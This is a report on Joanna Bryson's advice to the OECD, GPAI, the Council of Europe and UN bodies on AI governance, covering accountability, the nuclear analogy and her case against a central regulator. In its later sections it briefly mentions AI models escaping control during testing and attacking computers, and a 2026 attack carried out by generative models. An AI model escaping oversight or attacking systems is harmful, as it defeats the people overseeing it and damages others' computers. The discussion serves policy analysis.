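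*OECD Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Perset and Nishigata, 2018), a set of slides for a meeting of parliamentarians, listed the 2016 forum and the 2017 conference as past steps in the work, and the report and the Principles as the next steps. Bryson spoke at both events but had no documented part in drafting the Principles.

### Later OECD events

The OECD continued to invite Bryson. At the February 2022 roundtable on migration, she spoke about the limits of digitalisation and whether governments can guarantee fundamental rights. She also rejected blockchain in an answer that she later found missing from the summary. She notes that the next speaker agreed with her about blockchain. If so, the summary left out a point that two speakers had made.

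On 22 May 2025, Bryson was a discussant at an online event called "Will AI make us more productive?", where the OECD's Peter Gal and Boris Cournède presented. Her CV does not include her comments. In the 2019 chapter, she had suggested that productivity seemed to stand still despite new technology partly because official figures miss some of what the economy produces, since customers now do unpaid work for companies, such as bagging their own groceries, and give data in exchange for online services.

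### How GPAI worked

Fifteen founding members, among them Germany and the EU, launched GPAI in June 2020 to connect research on AI with practice. France and Canada led the project. Governments nominated GPAI's experts, who then worked independently of them. Germany initially nominated nine, including Bryson.

GPAI had four working groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. The Hertie School announced that the experts in each group would choose issues together, start projects and present recommendations to the member governments. But a Steering Committee developed work plans and set up the groups, according to Digital Watch's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*. The committee had five government members and six from outside government. A Council was responsible for all major decisions. Centres in Montreal and Paris supported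 the projects, and the OECD hosted the secretariat.

GPAI's reports were not binding, so their effect depended on members wanting the advice. Bryson was optimistic about this when she joined, saying that the backing of so many "forward-thinking governments" made it likely that the work would have a real impact.

### Bryson's roles and the term "responsible AI"

Bryson was a nominated expert from July 2020 to July 2023 and a founding member of the working group on responsible AI. She found the assignment "somewhat ironic", because she had long argued that only humans can be responsible, and the term "responsible AI", taken literally, describes the machine as responsible. But she also said that digital technology can make governments and companies more transparent, and so make it easier to hold powerful people to account.

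The group's full mission largely meets her objection. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation whose co-founder Virginia Dignum also joined the group, quotes it as the "responsible development, use and governance of human-centred AI systems". That wording places the responsibility on people. Bryson's CV also gives the group a longer name, "Responsible Development, Use and Governance of AI". However, the short name remained in common use and was the one people outside GPAI were most likely to see.

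The group started with 32 experts, led by the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Raja Chatila. In January 2021 Bryson became one of the two founding co-chairs of its subcommittee on AI governance. This gave her more say than an ordinary member, but her CV entry for the post lists no report or recommendation by the subcommittee, so the post is evidence of her standing in the group but doesn't show that she affected policy.

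In November 2022 she gave a talk in Paris called "EU, OECD, GPAI — keeping AI good". After her term at GPAI ended, she returned for its December 2023 summit in Delhi, where she joined a panel on "Mitigating Social Risks For A Safe And Resilient Society" with Gabriela Ramos of UNESCO and six others. Her CV gives only the titles of the talk and the panel, not what she argued or how she judged GPAI's work.

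### The merger with the OECD

In July 2024 GPAI's members and the OECD agreed to combine the partnership with the OECD's work on AI. The governments said they wanted to work together to put the OECD AI Principles into practice. The OECD already ran GPAI's secretariat, and all but six of GPAI's 28 member countries (Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore) belonged to the OECD.

The merged body kept the GPAI name. Its 44 member countries, the 38 in the OECD and six others, take part as equals. The merger gave GPAI more members but ended its four years as a separate organisation.

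## Advice to the Council of Europe and the United Nations

Bryson spoke to the Council of Europe while it was deciding whether AI needed a treaty. A treaty would go further than the OECD's AI principles, which are not binding.

### From Helsinki to CAHAI

On 26 February 2019 Bryson spoke on "Artificial Intelligence and Human Accountability" at a conference in Helsinki that the Council of Europe held jointly with Finland. Hers was the first talk after the ministers' welcome. The video clip titles on the Council's *Governing the Game Changer* (2019) page give some of her points. She argued against making robots legal persons, said AI had been pervasive for decades, warned of its potential for mass social control, and criticised governments for discussing it separately from cybersecurity.

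David Kaye, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, spoke later in the same session. In remarks he posted on Freedex, he said Bryson had already made clear the "ground truth" that AI is a human creation, and he concluded that human rights and accountability must govern it. According to the Council of Europe's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) page, the conference concluded that algorithms should not compromise equality before the law, and asked the Council to keep developing guidelines for particular sectors.

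In May 2019, 47 governments agreed to start work, as a Council director recalled in Digital Watch's *Human rights & AI wrongs*. That September, the Council's Committee of Ministers assigned CAHAI to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible and what it might contain.

Bryson gave the opening keynote at CAHAI's second meeting, held online from 6 to 8 July 2020, but attended only the first day. On 25 September she took part as an expert when the culture and science committee of the Council's Parliamentary Assembly discussed "Artificial Intelligence and the Human". Her CV lists both events and her role in each, but not what she advised.

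CAHAI adopted its feasibility study that December. The study proposed nine principles and priorities, based on rights that international law already protects, according to *Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021), an introduction to it for the general public. CAHAI concluded that existing rules were inadequate and that AI needed a new legal framework. Bryson had written the year before that legislation need not change at all if courts and regulators held companies to account. If she repeated this in July, she did not persuade the committee. But she had also praised the EU's use of treaties to agree standards, so she may well have welcomed a new framework.

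### What the treaty requires

A successor committee negotiated the Framework Convention, which opened for signature in September 2024. Bryson's CV lists no part in the negotiations.

The treaty requires states to ensure accountability when AI harms human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Where a system could significantly affect human rights, they must ensure that somebody documents it, that authorised bodies can see the documents, and that the people affected can challenge decisions and complain. This is close to the audit Bryson proposed to the Lords. States must also ensure that people know when they are dealing with a machine, where the context calls for it, which resembles the rule against illusions in the Principles of Robotics. The treaty sets no product liability rule and does not address legal personality for machines.

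The treaty also requires less of companies than Bryson does. Its rules apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each state can either apply the same rules or take "other appropriate measures". The treaty does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Bryson's argument starts with the company that makes or sells the product, and the treaty leaves states the most freedom in how they regulate such companies.

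The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council, to come into force. It had not done so by 15 December 2025, when Michael O'Flaherty, the Council's Commissioner for Human Rights, told parliamentarians in London that it "comes to nothing until it is ratified".

Bryson had advised O'Flaherty earlier that year. She met one of his office's advisers privately in Strasbourg on 13 February. On 27 and 28 May, she was one of 12 experts at a consultation he convened in Paris. Bryson and O'Flaherty had also sat on the same panel about AI regulation in July 2021.

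Some of what O'Flaherty said in London also appears in Bryson's writing. He warned overseers not to befriend what he called "a piece of kit to be controlled", and he rejected the industry's claim that algorithms are a "magic box" nobody can inspect. He also wanted a broad definition of AI, stronger regulators, and oversight of security and military uses, which he said states do badly. He did not mention Bryson, and the academic he credited was Anu Bradford, for research on why Europe lags behind the United States in innovation. The overlap is weak evidence of Bryson's influence, because 11 other experts were also at the Paris meeting.

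### Roles at the United Nations

Bryson's UN work falls into three areas, and her CV usually records her role without her advice.

| Purpose | Date | What she did |
|---|---|---|
| Military AI | August 2019 | Spoke at a meeting in New York on the militarisation of AI, which the UN's disarmament office organised with two US policy organisations |
| | April 2021 | Took part in an exercise on the human element in autonomous weapons, run by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute |
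| | From September 2023 | Joined the core group of experts in a dialogue on responsible AI for peace and security, run by the disarmament office and SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute |
| Ethics | From April 2023 | Served on UNESCO's Women4Ethical AI platform |
| Institutional design | April 2019 | Advised Assistant Secretary-General Fabrizio Hochschild |
| | August 2022 | Took part in a consultation on digital governance for the UN's advisory board on multilateralism |
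| | August 2024 | Advised the technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, on the agenda of the UN's AI Advisory Body |

The official topic of the 2019 consultation was human control and AI, but Bryson notes that the participants mostly discussed social media. The 2024 meeting took place a month before the Advisory Body published its final report, so she had little time to influence it.

Women4Ethical AI has 17 members and works for the equal representation of women in the design and use of AI. The Hertie School cites UNESCO figures showing that women make up 20% of technical staff at machine learning companies and 12% of AI researchers. The platform supports UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which Bryson considers the best international work on the subject. UNESCO adopted the Recommendation in 2021, before she joined the platform.

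The clearest acknowledgement of Bryson's contribution is in the April 2025 report on AI from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency. UNCTAD's technology section had consulted her in November 2024.

### Why nobody should trust AI

In *No One Should Trust AI*, an essay for the United Nations University, Bryson (2018) wrote that trust is a relationship between peers in which one believes the other's promises without knowing for certain what the other will do. Someone who lends money to a neighbour, for example, relies on the neighbour's word. A program is not a person's peer, so on this definition nobody can trust it.

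She also argued that nobody should need to. Developers can find out how likely a system is to do its task, and can keep records that show who is at fault when it fails. She wanted them to log who wrote what code, when and why, which software libraries and data they used, and what hardware they developed the system on. They should test the system before release, monitor it afterwards, and be liable for damage unless they can prove they did all this. She gave the example of driverless cars, writing that after every death involving one, the world had learned within a week what the car perceived, how it interpreted this and why it acted as it did.

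In a summary in *Posts in 2018*, on her website, Bryson (2018) wrote that "trust isn't needed" when people know for certain who is at fault. The same page describes her study with Paul Rauwolf of how trust evolves when people have only partial information. The study found that people need less trust the more they know.

Bryson defines trust more narrowly than most people do. Patients trust surgeons who know far more than they do, and people say they trust a bridge. Most people will never read a developer's logs, so they would still have to trust the auditors and courts that do. Bryson would probably agree, because she wants accountability to make human institutions more trustworthy. The assumption that developers can know a system will perform "only that task" is more doubtful, because it suits a driverless car better than a general-purpose agent.

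The essay says local prosecutors should do most of the enforcement, with help from specialist regulators at every level. Because many AI companies operate across borders, countries would also need to coordinate. Bryson suggested that they could agree on standards by treaty and implement them separately, as EU members do, and might one day negotiate treaties with the companies.

### The nuclear comparison

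In a blog post on "AI for good" projects, Bryson (2021) compared AI with nuclear technology. She argued that governments would still have to control nuclear weapons no matter how much clean electricity nuclear power stations produced, and that good uses of AI likewise do not cancel out bad ones. Good uses can also have dangerous by-products, she wrote, such as the ability to predict how people will vote or who will start an opposition party.

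Two years later she and David Backovsky, a security researcher at the Hertie School, used the comparison in *Going Nuclear?* (2023) to call for a new, centralised AI agency. Their model was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites and helps countries use nuclear technology safely. They wanted the new agency to combine political and technical expertise and to be independent enough to contradict powerful members. The IAEA did this in 2003, when its head told the UN Security Council that his inspectors had found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, despite pressure from the United States.

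Bryson's experience at GPAI was part of the reason. The article describes GPAI's first three years as "deeply frustrating for many experts", who had to choose their own projects and had little contact with the governments they were supposed to advise. The partnership's terms ruled out developing high-level norms or policy, and its steering committee took this to mean that experts could not study AI governance at all.

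Critics had already attacked the nuclear model. CNAS's *Every Country Is on Its Own on AI* (2023), from a Washington think tank, called the hope of building such an institution fast enough "likely a pipe dream". Backovsky and Bryson answered several objections:

| Objection | Their answer |
|---|---|
| Nuclear governance took too long to develop. | The IAEA needed years to build expertise before the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, so governments should create an AI agency before they have a treaty. |
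| AI is digital and spreads easily. | Computing needs chips, energy and space, and US controls on chip exports already resemble nuclear ones. |
| Nuclear technology has fewer uses. | The IAEA also deals with medicine, agriculture and law enforcement. |
| American power did more than international cooperation. | American leadership and the IAEA depended on each other. |
| The politics are wrong. | Governments founded the IAEA early in the Cold War. The Reagan administration rejected an international climate panel in 1985 but backed one by 1988. |

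The answer about chips is only partly convincing. An inspector could look for the large data centres that companies need to train advanced models, but a trained model, unlike uranium, is a file that people can copy and run on much less hardware. The answer about timing is more convincing, because an agency would take years to recruit and train inspectors whether or not a treaty was ready.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear governance. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that the comparison inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for each sector, which is close to what Bryson now tells the UN.

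### Her later case against a central regulator

The advice Bryson has given the UN on her own has been much warier of central authority. In *On Global AI Governance*, an open letter to the technology envoy's office in August 2023, Bryson (2023) opposed a single set of laws for the whole world. She wrote that countries differ in history, resources and neighbours, and that companies find it harder to capture all their governments when regulation varies. She expected large countries and regional unions to become regulatory hubs, with the UN perhaps helping them to coordinate.

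This can be reconciled with *Going Nuclear?*, which she recommended in the same letter. The IAEA inspects and reports, but governments write and enforce their own laws, and an AI agency could work the same way. Her later texts are harder to reconcile with that article. In *Notes for UN global dialogue on AI*, from April 2026, Bryson (2026) wrote that the UN should never try to become a "weaponisable centralised enforcer". *Going Nuclear?* had argued in 2023 that the existing organisations lacked the centralisation that global governance needed. She does not explain the change, but Backovsky may have been keener on a central agency than she was, and other people were also moving away from the idea. By March 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), the search for a single institution had faded, and many people expected several overlapping ones.

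Bryson's most detailed criticism of the UN's plans is *AI Is Not a Unitary Actor* (2024), which she wrote with her student Barbora Bromová in response to the interim report of the UN's AI Advisory Body, a group of 39 experts. She objected that the report treated AI as a single thing that acts, "like a monster from space". She described AI as a set of programming techniques and digital services whose effects depend on how people use them, and therefore wanted the Advisory Body to ask how governments' obligations have changed now that AI exists. In response to the report's claim that AI threatened language diversity, she asked whether it did so more than the BBC or Hollywood.

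Bryson separated problems that need near-global agreement, such as a wealth tax, from those where cooperation merely helps, such as technical standards for transparency. For most other problems, she preferred to let countries make their own laws. Where the UN sought agreement, she said it should not tolerate countries that use a veto, but encourage them to join by offering access to digital products or a share of the revenue.

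There is a serious case for a stronger global regulator. Tech Policy Press' *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report* points out that Western and Chinese laws do little for people outside those jurisdictions, who may suffer from AI's demands on labour and resources or miss its benefits. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) raises the problem of how governments could be sure that nobody is secretly training an unsafe model. A country cannot ban a dangerous product from its market if it does not know the product exists. If a developer loses control of a model during testing, the model can also attack computers in countries where the company sells nothing.

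Bryson's main objection to a single regulator is that it would give powerful companies a single target. She accused "oversized actors" of pushing for a global jurisdiction that resembles the one where they had grown too powerful. Separate jurisdictions can try different rules and learn from each other, and if one fails the others still work. She did not expect these differences to splinter the internet badly, because companies will not serve very small markets, which gives countries a reason to harmonise their laws.

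This is a good argument about search engines and social media, where a company needs access to customers. It does not cover secret training or a model that escapes during a test. In 2024 she accepted that a system might temporarily escape control, but compared this to stock market "flash crashes" and airline pricing errors, which people quickly fixed. She also called generative AI a relatively unimportant part of automation. Both judgements look dated after the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which generative models carried out. Her proposal with Backovsky handles this danger better, because international inspectors could examine a company's safeguards before anything escaped, without needing the power to write every country's AI laws.

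### Bargaining power and shared utilities

Without a central enforcer, countries need another way to make large companies obey them, and Bryson proposes that they bargain together. In Gulan's January 2026 interview, *Your Strength Is Your Aggregate GDP × Your Motivation to Stay Unified*, she said a country must first write its laws and then find the power to enforce them, which only cooperation can provide. The title is her rule for how much power a group has.

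She gave no way of measuring motivation, so the numbers in this example of the rule are invented. If a bloc has a combined GDP of $20 trillion and a motivation of 0.4 out of 1, because its members keep making separate deals, its strength is 20 × 0.4 = 8. A bloc with a GDP of $12 trillion and a motivation of 0.9 has a strength of 10.8, so it is the stronger negotiator despite its smaller economy. A company can weaken either bloc by offering one member a good deal, which lowers the bloc's motivation but not its GDP.

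Bryson considers the EU the best example of cooperation between countries. She says its members harmonised their laws after a long history of "blowing each other to bits". She would use trade treaties to enforce this cooperation, for instance to make AI companies pay for the data they use. She also warned that a foreign government might be able to switch off a country's devices or block their upgrades, a dependence that groups of countries could reduce by having more suppliers.

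In her *Full response to the April 2026 UN Consultation*, Bryson (2026) admitted that even the EU is not strong enough to face "two super-powered economies" alone. She wrote that the EU provides at least a fifth of the American technology giants' revenue, but that its main problem has been enforcing its own laws. She wanted it to work with other middle powers. She had also heard that the African Union finds it hard to harmonise regulation, but that its members can still threaten a collective boycott if a company disrespects one member's laws.

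Bryson proposed that the UN help countries negotiate treaties to jointly regulate what she calls transnational utilities and share the revenue. These are a few digital services, such as search, online advertising, operating systems and cloud computing, that grow so large that competition rarely keeps them in check. She wrote that one company has about 90% of search, whereas governments used to act against monopolies with as little as 10% of a market. The proposal revives the international redistribution she suggested in her work for the OECD, but limits it to a few services, which would make it easier to negotiate.

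### The UN's new bodies and Guterres's call

The UN has not created the agency that Backovsky and Bryson wanted. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up two weaker bodies that cannot inspect companies or enforce rules: a scientific panel of 40 experts who assess AI, and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss it.

The Dialogue fits Bryson's view that the UN should bring countries together and spread good practice. In her April reply, she said the first Dialogue would succeed if it put human accountability first, treated AI as a product that carries legal liability, and recognised the need to invest in regulators. She wanted "no nonsense" about AI itself being an existential threat. She also suggested inviting individual states from within India, China and the United States, and paying attention to travel as well as online access.

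The scientific panel fits her views less well. In 2024 she objected to calling governance bodies "observatories" because the word implies that AI, like the stars, is beyond anyone's control. *Going Nuclear?* had already criticised early plans for GPAI that treated AI like the climate. The panel could meet her objection by studying particular systems and the companies that run them, which would give regulators evidence they could use.

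On 23 November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Independent inspectors who report to governments would be close to what Bryson and Backovsky recommended in 2023. If the oversight body could also impose penalties worldwide, it would be the central enforcer Bryson warned the UN against in April.
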